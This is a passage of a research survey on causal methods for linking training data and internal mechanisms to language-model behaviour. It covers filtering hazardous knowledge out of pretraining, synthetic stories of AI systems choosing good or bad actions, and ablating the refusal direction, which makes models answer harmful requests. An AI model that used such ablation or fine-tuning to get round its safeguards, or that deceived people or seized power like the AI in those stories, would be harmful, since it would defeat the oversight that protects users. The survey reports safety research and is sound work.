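The document that states a fact may not be the one that caused the model's answer. A distractor might make the model more likely to answer in the required format without teaching it which answer is right. Matlin and colleagues cite fact-tracing work in which influential documents never stated the fact but taught the model what kind of answer usually goes with that kind of question. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test on an existing benchmark of real facts, removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most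 documents, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

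## What happens when the training data are deliberately changed?

Attribution researchers retrain models to check their scores, but retraining can also be the whole experiment. A group trains one model on the original data and another on data it has changed, then compares what the two models do. If $Y$ is the measured behaviour, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the original and changed datasets, the experiment estimates

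$$\text{total effect}=\mathbb E[Y\mid do(D=d_1)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid do(D=d_0)].$$

The $do$ means that the experimenters set the dataset themselves, instead of comparing models that happened to have different ones. The averages are over random starting values and data orders. The effect is "total" because it includes everything the change in data did to the parameters, in any part of the model.

Barez and colleagues think controlled changes to the data would give the strongest evidence about how training data affect models, but note that researchers rarely make them at a realistic scale because of the cost. Small artificial tasks are cheaper, and researchers have used them to find, for example, which properties of data produce in-context learning.

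### Early estimates without retraining

In 2022, researchers mostly worked with models that already existed. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appear in the Pile and gave arithmetic problems to three models trained on it. They measured the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, solved 36% of the multiplication problems, with a gap of 78 percentage points, and 88% of the addition problems, with a gap of 17 points. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between problems with 23 and 24 as the multiplicand.

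Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Part of the gap could come from differences in how hard the arithmetic is, because round numbers are probably common in text and easy to multiply by. When the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to get a causal estimate without retraining. They asked whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with whichever place appears most often near Obama's name, ignoring the word "born". They drew a graph of what they assumed causes what, and used it to choose which confounders $Z$ to adjust for:

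$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Here $X$ indicates whether a place is the one that appears most often with the subject in the data, $Y$ indicates whether the model predicts that place, and $Z$ is the number of times the subject and place appear together. The formula compares cases with the same $z$, then averages over all values of $z$. Elazar and colleagues found significant effects of this shortcut and two others across 32 models: repeating a sentence memorised from the data, and choosing the word that most often goes with a phrase such as "was born in".

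These estimates depend on the accuracy of the graph, which the researchers revised in discussion until they agreed on it. If they left out a common cause, the formula gives a biased estimate, and they cannot detect the bias from the data. Experimenters who choose the training data themselves do not need the graph.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether a model fails to learn about a dangerous subject if its training data leave that subject out. The subject they chose was biology that someone could misuse.

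The experiment compared three models trained from scratch. The baseline model learned from unfiltered web text. For the other two, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter removed the same documents in the main stage, but in the final stage a text classifier readmitted almost half of the flagged documents. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing the flagged documents with other text, rather than only removing them.

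O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of the subject with a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for the dangerous material. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format that presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. In this format the filtered models scored no better than chance. On tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline.

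### Absent or unexpressed?

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it has it but the test fails to bring it out. Further training helps to tell these apart, because a model should recover knowledge it already has faster than it can learn something new.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with a baseline model that had undergone circuit breaking, a treatment applied after pretraining that disrupts the activations produced by dangerous text. The circuit-broken model also scored low. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The circuit-broken model quickly regained much of its knowledge. The articles could not have taught it this knowledge, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters. The filtered models' scores did not change.

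O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the subject itself. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as the safeguards added after pretraining withstood. This would be expected if the filtered models had to learn the facts from scratch. It does not prove that they had no prior knowledge of the subject, since, as the researchers acknowledge, a better attack might have recovered more.

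The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed stored facts but left the models able to read about the subject and use what they read, an ability that a closed-book test does not measure. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking did impair the use of such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

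The experiment did not cover larger models, models trained to follow instructions, or practical tasks, and it included only one training run for each dataset. O'Brien and colleagues did not determine how a model's ignorance is reflected in its internal mechanisms, but they released their models partly so that others could investigate.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A blocklist discards a whole document because of a few terms and keeps one that mentions the subject only in passing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

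To label the tokens, they took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for an existing model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the entire corpus. They used the autoencoder only for labelling, so the experiment does not show whether the new models have medical features of their own.

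One version of token filtering lets the model read the medical tokens but gives it no gradient for predicting them. The other replaces them with a placeholder. Both versions preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. With token filtering, the correctness of their free-form answers to health questions fell by a factor of ten or more, according to an AI judge.

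The most striking number is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model with placeholders, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. It means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss on medical text with a 7,000th of the compute. Such ratios are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the unfiltered loss follows $L\propto C^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\text{slowdown}=\left(\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

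where both losses come from models trained with the same compute. With $\alpha=0.05$, for example, a loss 56% higher gives a slowdown of about 7,000. The figure does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine.

The filtered models could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to separate medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the baseline, but they did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar tokens without learning much about what the unfamiliar ones meant.

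This may explain a result that surprised the researchers. When they trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones, the model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the baseline and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The probe results fit the proposed explanation, but nobody altered the signal the probes detect to see whether refusals changed.

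The classifier selects tokens about medicine, which are not always the ones that teach a model medicine. Attribution studies have found documents that influence a model's output about a fact without stating it, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter could miss such text. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

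### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

The same approach can test whether training text changes how a model tends to behave, as opposed to which facts it has learned. Web text contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to associate AI systems with this behaviour might behave the same way when a prompt describes it as an AI system.

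Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The baseline started from the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues. They trained the second model on data with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on all the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then described such choices to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it a good and a bad action.

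| Training data | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Thousands of synthetic documents covered the situation in each article question. None covered the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on those questions is better evidence that the good examples had a general effect. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions, and on the article questions they moved the model from 45% to 51%, where random choice would give 50%.

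Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Oddly, the model that had read extra bad examples also chose the bad action less often than the baseline, perhaps because later training can suppress a behaviour more easily if the model already represents it clearly.

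This would fit O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities. Other groups had found that removing toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn precise facts but can become toxic or compliant without them, and that examples of bad behaviour may help it learn what to avoid. Tice and colleagues' results support part of this, because adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than removing discussion of AI did.

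The good examples also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of training before the instruction stage, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. After all the training, models made bad choices in 15% of cases, compared with 13% when the examples were present throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. The examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on bad examples causes broader misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues did not test long tasks, tool use or the reinforcement learning that companies now use. A choice between two written options also may not predict what a model does when it can act.

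More than one internal change could have produced these scores. The stories may have altered how the model represents an AI assistant, which would affect every decision it makes in that role. Or they may have made it favour cautious, cooperative answers whichever character it plays. Asking the model to answer as a human character would help separate these explanations, but even a clear result would not identify the features or attention heads involved. The four models are well suited to a search for the internal difference because their training data differ mainly in the text about AI.

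### Effects on the data that remain

Filtering can also change what a model reveals about texts that stay in the dataset. To study this, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses from a public archive into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced.

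In one experiment, researchers removed from the training data all the addresses that the fine-tuned model had revealed, then fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not. They had to repeat this four times before the same prompts produced no more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check that this was not just variation between runs, they fine-tuned five more models on the full data. The models trained with addresses removed revealed more new addresses than these every time.

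The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity under the first model, so it was probably close to generating them. Borkar and colleagues compare this to the layers of an onion. A person who asks a company to delete their address may expose someone else's, even if the company retrains the model properly.

Adding data could expose addresses too. The researchers built ten datasets, each containing all the addresses in the previous one plus some new ones. With random sampling, the model usually revealed more of the old addresses after training on more new ones. For the smallest set of addresses, the number revealed rose about 7.5-fold.

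Text that appears later in a single training run can have a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an email address became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. They went back to the preceding checkpoint, removed text that shared names with those addresses, and trained again. In 167 cases (94%), the address stayed hidden. But some would have stayed hidden whatever the researchers changed. In a smaller test with four addresses, replacing the later text with a random selection kept them hidden in about 64% of trials. The overlapping names therefore explain some of the difference between 64% and 94%, though four addresses are too few to say how much. All these experiments involved fine-tuning and email addresses, so the size of the effect in pretraining, or for other personal details, is unknown.

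### The same texts in a different order

Because the effect of a text depends on what came before it, two models can train on exactly the same texts and still differ. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on text $a$ and one on text $b$. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on each text at the starting point. To second order in the learning rate, the final parameters with $a$ first, minus those with $b$ first, are

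$$\eta^2\,(H_b\,g_a-H_a\,g_b).$$

The difference is small for one pair, but training has many steps, and an optimiser that carries averages from one step to the next can increase it. The fall in bad choices from 45% to 9% is probably too large for data order to explain. The loss of two to four points on ability tests might be partly noise, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for the repeated runs that would have settled this.

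Researchers can also deliberately change the order of the training data. Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) trained 6-billion-parameter models on texts in chronological order and compared them with models trained on shuffled texts (*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*). Both kinds of model had about the same general language understanding. The chronological models had more up-to-date knowledge and were more precise about when things were true, while the shuffled models knew most about older periods, possibly because the data repeat older facts more often.

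Other orderings have less predictable benefits. In *On the impact of pretraining data ordering* (2026), Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues found that order affected how their models learned and what they represented, but did not consistently improve performance. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that substantial early training on one kind of text made it harder for small models to learn another kind later. The problem shrank as models grew from 100 million to a billion parameters. Larger models also had less overlap between the units they used for the two kinds of text, which suggests that they had room to learn the second without overwriting the first. But this is a correlation across model sizes, and it became less reliable when the researchers counted only strongly active units.

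A model's activations may even record the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model learned about different sets of entities in successive rounds of fine-tuning. Linear probes on its activations could then distinguish entities learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probes. Differences in the size of the activations, or in the model's loss or confidence, did not seem to explain this. A probe can read information that the model never uses, so researchers would have to change the activations to test whether this record affects the model's answers.

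## How is a mechanism shown to produce a behaviour?

To show that part of a finished model produces a behaviour, researchers test whether that part is necessary or sufficient for it. They often begin by reading the model's activations without changing them, which takes less effort.

### Reading activations

A linear probe takes an activation vector $h$ as its input. To study refusal, a researcher collects activations from many prompts at one layer, labels each prompt by whether the model refused it, and fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

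$$p(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

matches the labels. The result is the probe's accuracy on prompts that played no part in the fitting. The model itself runs unchanged, so a high accuracy is evidence of neither necessity nor sufficiency. It shows only that a linear classifier can recover refusal from that layer.

A model may not use the information that a probe detects. For example, a probe might detect the topic of weapons while the model's refusal depends on other directions in its activations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which a probe was accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

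This objection matters less if the probe is used only as an alarm, because an alarm has to predict behaviour but doesn't have to explain it. The probe still needs a fair comparison with other ways of raising the alarm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on 15 models, alongside classifiers given only the text. At the same rate of false alarms, the probes did no better than treating the model's refusals as the alarm.

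### Removing and replacing activations

Researchers can put a number on the result of an ablation. If $S$ is the set of ablated units and $M$ measures the behaviour, as the refusal rate does, Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

$$\text{necessity}(S)=1-\frac{\mathbb E[M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})]}{\mathbb E[M(\text{intact model})]}.$$

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests when intact and 18% after the ablation gives a score of 0.8.

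The reference value that replaces a unit's output can be zero, the unit's average over many prompts, or its value on a prompt that lacks the relevant information. Setting the output to zero also removes any constant amount the unit adds on every prompt, which later layers may depend on for unrelated computations. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant amount and removes only the variation between prompts. Researchers also ablate the same number of randomly chosen units to check that the damage is specific to the units they chose.

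A unit may contribute to a behaviour even if suppressing it has only a small effect, because other units may compensate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prakash and colleagues (2026) found "hydra" refusal features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones.

Activation patching takes its reference values from a second prompt. Suppose one version of a story introduces Ottoline Varga and another introduces Ottoline Lindqvist, and both stop at the second "Ottoline". Let $M$ be the model's score for "Varga" minus its score for "Lindqvist", and suppose it is 5 on the first prompt and −5 on the second. A researcher runs the second prompt again but overwrites one attention head's output with its output from the first. If $M$ rises to 1, the head has recovered

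$$\frac{1-(-5)}{5-(-5)}=0.6$$

of the difference. Its output is therefore partly sufficient to produce "Varga". Patching in the opposite direction tests necessity.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. These two prompts differ only in the surname, so patching can locate the units that carry the surname. A unit that detects only that a name is repeating has much the same output on both prompts, so overwriting it changes almost nothing, even if the unit is important.

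A stricter test of whether a whole circuit is sufficient overwrites everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Finding the circuit takes many such tests. The program ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting those with little effect. Edge attribution patching estimates every connection's effect at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient of $M$. Like an influence function, this is a first-order estimate, so it can be wrong where the output responds nonlinearly.

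### Steering, and tracing circuits in a replacement model

Steering can test whether a direction in a model's activations is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. If adding the direction produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient at that strength and place in the model. Removing it tests whether it is necessary. Researchers apply both operations to many properties, including the persona features involved in emergent misalignment.

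All these tests need a candidate unit or direction. Circuit tracing, as Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed it, proposes candidates for a single prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of the MLP layers from a few active features. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose steps people can label. A program then calculates how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one. If a source feature has strength $z_s$, writes the vector $v_{\text{out}}$, and passes through a linear map $J$ to a target feature that reads along $v_{\text{in}}$, its contribution is

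$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,v_{\text{in}}^\top J\,v_{\text{out}},$$

summed over the layers to which it writes. The map is linear because the method holds the attention patterns and the rescaling steps fixed at their values for that prompt.

The result is a graph running from the prompt's tokens to the predicted token. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it does not by itself show that its features are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour in the original model. Researchers still have to test this by ablating or steering those features in the original. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, so the graph may omit part of the mechanism. The graph also does not explain why each head attended where it did, because the attention patterns are fixed.

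### The refusal direction

The best-known case to combine removal and addition is refusal in chat models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran sets of harmful and harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average activations:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{harm}}}h(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{safe}}}h(p).$$

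Here $h(p)$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position after the instruction. Each layer and position gives a candidate, and the researchers chose among them using separate validation prompts.

For the necessity test they removed the direction at every layer and position, using the unit vector $\hat r=r/\|r\|$:

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^\top h.$$

The share of harmful requests that Llama-3 8B answered with a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. In the sufficiency test, adding $r$ at a single layer while the models processed harmless requests made them refuse those requests too.

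Removing the refusal direction had a fairly specific effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, note that it did little harm on most ability tests except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In their own runs, Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. A control in audio language models supports the claim that the choice of direction matters. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measured the log-odds of a model's first token starting an opener such as "I'm sorry" rather than one such as "Sure". Removing random directions changed these log-odds by at most 0.02.

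These results established that one direction could control refusal. Later work went after the word "single". Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left ordinary answers unchanged. They then extended the search to whole regions of the form

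$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\},$$

leaving out the zero vector, where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal.

Directions at right angles can still interact, because removing one changes the input to later layers and may weaken the other there. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are unaffected by removing the others, and found several.

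Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request that a model might turn down, including harmful ones, ones missing necessary information, and ones that treat the model as a person with a body. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B raised refusals from a baseline of 50%, set by design, to between 92% and 100% on harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% on benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some made the model talk about not being human, and others made it say tersely that it was confused.

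Removing a direction gave a different picture. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Source of the direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Crimes and torts | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Benign prompts that sound harmful | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
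| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Nearly every direction was sufficient to cause refusal, but few were necessary for it. The mixed direction's success suggests that the kinds of refusal share a component that no direction from a single kind isolates well. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect in the first row of the table.

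Arditi and colleagues named the original direction for its effect and left open what it represents. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so subtracting their average activations mixes the two. Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since reported that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and Zhang and Sun (2026) split the mechanism into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

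### Changing a behaviour by an unused route

Steering might make a model refuse through a mechanism that never operates when the model runs normally. In a small example of a kind that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, the activation consists of two numbers, $h=(a,b)$, and the output depends only on $b$. The value of $a$ is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, while $b$ is 0 on all prompts.

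Now take the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. A probe along $u$ separates the prompts perfectly. A researcher who patches the harmful prompt's value along $u$ into a harmless run gets

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\,u=(0,1),$$

so $b$ becomes 1 and the output changes. Removing $u$ from a harmful run changes the output too, since it leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$. Probing, patching and ablation would all point to $u$, although the model never distinguishes these prompts in its output.

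Patching the whole vector exposes the mistake, because replacing $(-1,0)$ with $(1,0)$ leaves $b$ at 0 and the output unchanged. Researchers can also check whether an intervention pushes activations outside the range they take on real prompts. The problem is more likely with directions found by optimising for an effect than with a difference in means, because the optimisation can select any direction that produces the effect. Strong steering raises the same doubt. When Gemma refuses nearly every benign request, the added vector has overridden whatever the model does to tell requests apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it does that.

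### Several circuits, several dictionaries

Two different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour on the prompts tested. Models often have redundant pathways, and methods that find circuits by gradient descent can be sensitive to the random seed and settings. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a successful ablation shows the effect of that ablation on those prompts, "not yet a unique localisation". A circuit can also fail to generalise. They cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) in which an ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit was brittle on other kinds of prompt.

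A stricter test checks an explanation's intermediate steps as well as its output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a program and compares it with the network step by step. Each step must agree with the corresponding layers when tested alone, and the steps must still agree when run in sequence. The second condition matters because small errors build up. If twenty steps are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all twenty are right only 82% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues also swap steps of the program into the network and check that its output stays the same. These tests rule out explanations that reach the right answer by the wrong steps, but they were applied only to small transformers trained on modular addition and a logic problem, and nobody has a complete program of this kind for a large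 language model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network must have one correct decomposition. Biologists can describe both a neuron firing and its ion channels opening without deciding which is the real mechanism. Similarly, one description of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for understanding how it generalises. This reasoning works when the descriptions are at different levels and agree, but not when two circuits predict different outputs for a new prompt. In that case at most one prediction is right, and running the prompt will show which is wrong.

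SAE features raise the same problem because they depend on the random seed. Barez and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who found that SAEs trained on the same data often share fewer than half their features. A feature's label can also mislead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed its role. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic labelling scores can be high even on random structure, so automatic labelling is not much of a safeguard.

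Frequent features with a clear meaning, however, tend to reappear across seeds, and broad groups of related features are more stable than the individual features in them. Claims about these frequent features or broad groups are therefore safer than claims about one rare feature. When researchers already know which concept they want, a direction fitted to labelled examples often works better than an SAE feature and does not require choosing a dictionary.

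Agreement between methods can also help show that a mechanism produces a behaviour. Joad and colleagues selected SAE features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. They could rebuild each of their 11 refusal directions from these features, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. They found a core of features shared across kinds of refusal and a longer tail tied to particular styles or subjects, which would explain why such different directions all cause refusal. However, both methods start from similar contrasts between prompts. The SAEs were also ready-made, and one trained from another seed might divide core from tail differently.

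### Saying what was changed and what was measured

Many of these disputes concern claims that go beyond what the experiments showed. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for every causal claim, the intervention and the estimand, which is the exact quantity the method is supposed to measure. They also ask which other explanations fit the evidence. Two different explanations can fit the same observations, and telling them apart then requires a test on which they predict different results.

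A researcher can make three different claims about refusal. The first is that activations at some layer predict it, which a probe can support. The second is that changing those activations changes the refusal rate over a set of prompts, which requires an intervention. The third is that a specific change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its safeguards) that it had complied with. A researcher can search for a change that works on that prompt, but cannot assume that it would work on another.

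The 2024 ablation result holds up well as a claim about one intervention and one set of harmful requests. Other directions with similar effects contradict only the stronger reading that refusal has a single direction, which the experiment did not test.

Some researchers see little need for such precision when a method already works in practice. Joshi and colleagues answer that a developer has to know when the method will keep working, for example against a jailbreak that was not in the test set. The developer can't tell this from a success rate on old prompts without also knowing why the method should work the same way on new ones.

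Such a result describes the model only after training. Ablating the refusal direction would give the same result whether safety training created that direction or strengthened one that pretraining had already produced. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found evidence that pretraining had already produced it. Base models, which had not yet had safety training, refused a substantial share of harmful requests, and refusal directions taken from the chat models also worked in them. The comparison does not identify the pretraining texts responsible or explain why the model came to refuse in this way and not another.

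## How do mechanisms form during training?

Researchers can watch a mechanism form during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can in principle record every parameter, activation and gradient in a training run, but in practice they work from saved checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced over the first 512 steps and then saved every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run uses about 300 billion.

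Comparing checkpoints shows when a structure appeared and what the model could do before and after. The order of events alone is weak evidence about causes, because many things improve together during training.

### Simple statistics first

The easiest way for a model to lower its loss is to learn how common each token is. If a token $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of the text, a model that knows these shares and ignores the context has an average loss of

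$$H_1=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

A model that also takes account of the preceding token can reach

$$H_2=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log p(y\mid x),$$

which is never higher than $H_1$. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, compared the predictions of two Pythia models with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in 10 million tokens of text. Both sets of predictions moved close to the true frequencies very early, while the loss was falling fastest, and the loss in this period approached the two values above. The models had learned little beyond these counts.

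In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. These models learned token pairs first, then longer phrases, including phrases with gaps in them. They then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads, whose sudden appearance is the best-known example of a mechanism forming during training.

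Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Part of the explanation may be that common patterns contribute to more updates. Gradient descent can also produce an order by itself, as Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 for networks without nonlinear functions. Take a network that multiplies its input by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and has to learn to multiply it by $s$, the strength of some correlation in the data. The loss is $\frac12(s-ab)^2$. If both parameters start at the same small value and the steps are very small, the product $w=ab$ changes at the rate

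$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2w(s-w).$$

Progress is slow while $w$ is small, because the gradient for each parameter contains the other parameter as a factor. It then speeds up, and levels off near $s$. Starting from $w_0$, the time to get halfway is

$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{w_0}-1\right).$$

With $w_0=0.001$, a correlation of strength 1 takes 3.5 units of time and one of strength 2 takes 1.9. The stronger correlation appears first, and each appears after a plateau even though the data do not change. Transformers are far from linear, so this is only a guide, but it shows that a sudden jump in ability can occur without a sudden change in the training texts.

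### Matching a feature across checkpoints

To follow features through a training run, researchers have to match them across checkpoints. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint doesn't establish which features match, because the dictionaries would differ partly due to the random seed, and a feature's direction can rotate as the model's parameters change.

Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once. For each token it takes in the activations $h^c$ from every checkpoint $c$ and computes a single list of strengths $z_i$, from which it rebuilds each checkpoint's activations using directions specific to that checkpoint:

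$$z=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c h^c+b\Big),\qquad \hat h^c=\sum_i z_i f_i^c+b^c.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak strengths to zero. Feature $i$ counts as the same feature at steps 2,000 and 100,000 because it has one pattern of activity over the texts, even if $f_i^c$ points in quite different directions at the two steps. The training penalty grows with $z_i\|f_i^c\|$, so the length of $f_i^c$ shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help the reconstruction. Ge and colleagues therefore treat this length as the feature's strength. To check this, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the length rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

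A crosscoder cannot easily describe a feature whose meaning changes during training. If a direction responds first to "teachers" and later to all plural nouns, the crosscoder has to represent it either as two features, one weakening and one strengthening, or as a single feature that mixes both meanings. Ge and colleagues saw some very active features split in this way.

One study applied crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 training checkpoints. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A feature's direction before this step was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards. Directions then changed slowly, and most features that had formed lasted for most of the run.

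More complex features tended to peak later, though only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from the texts that activated them, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order is clearer for particular kinds of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated sequences arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads normally form well before step 10,000, so when a mechanism is said to emerge depends on whether one looks at heads or at features.

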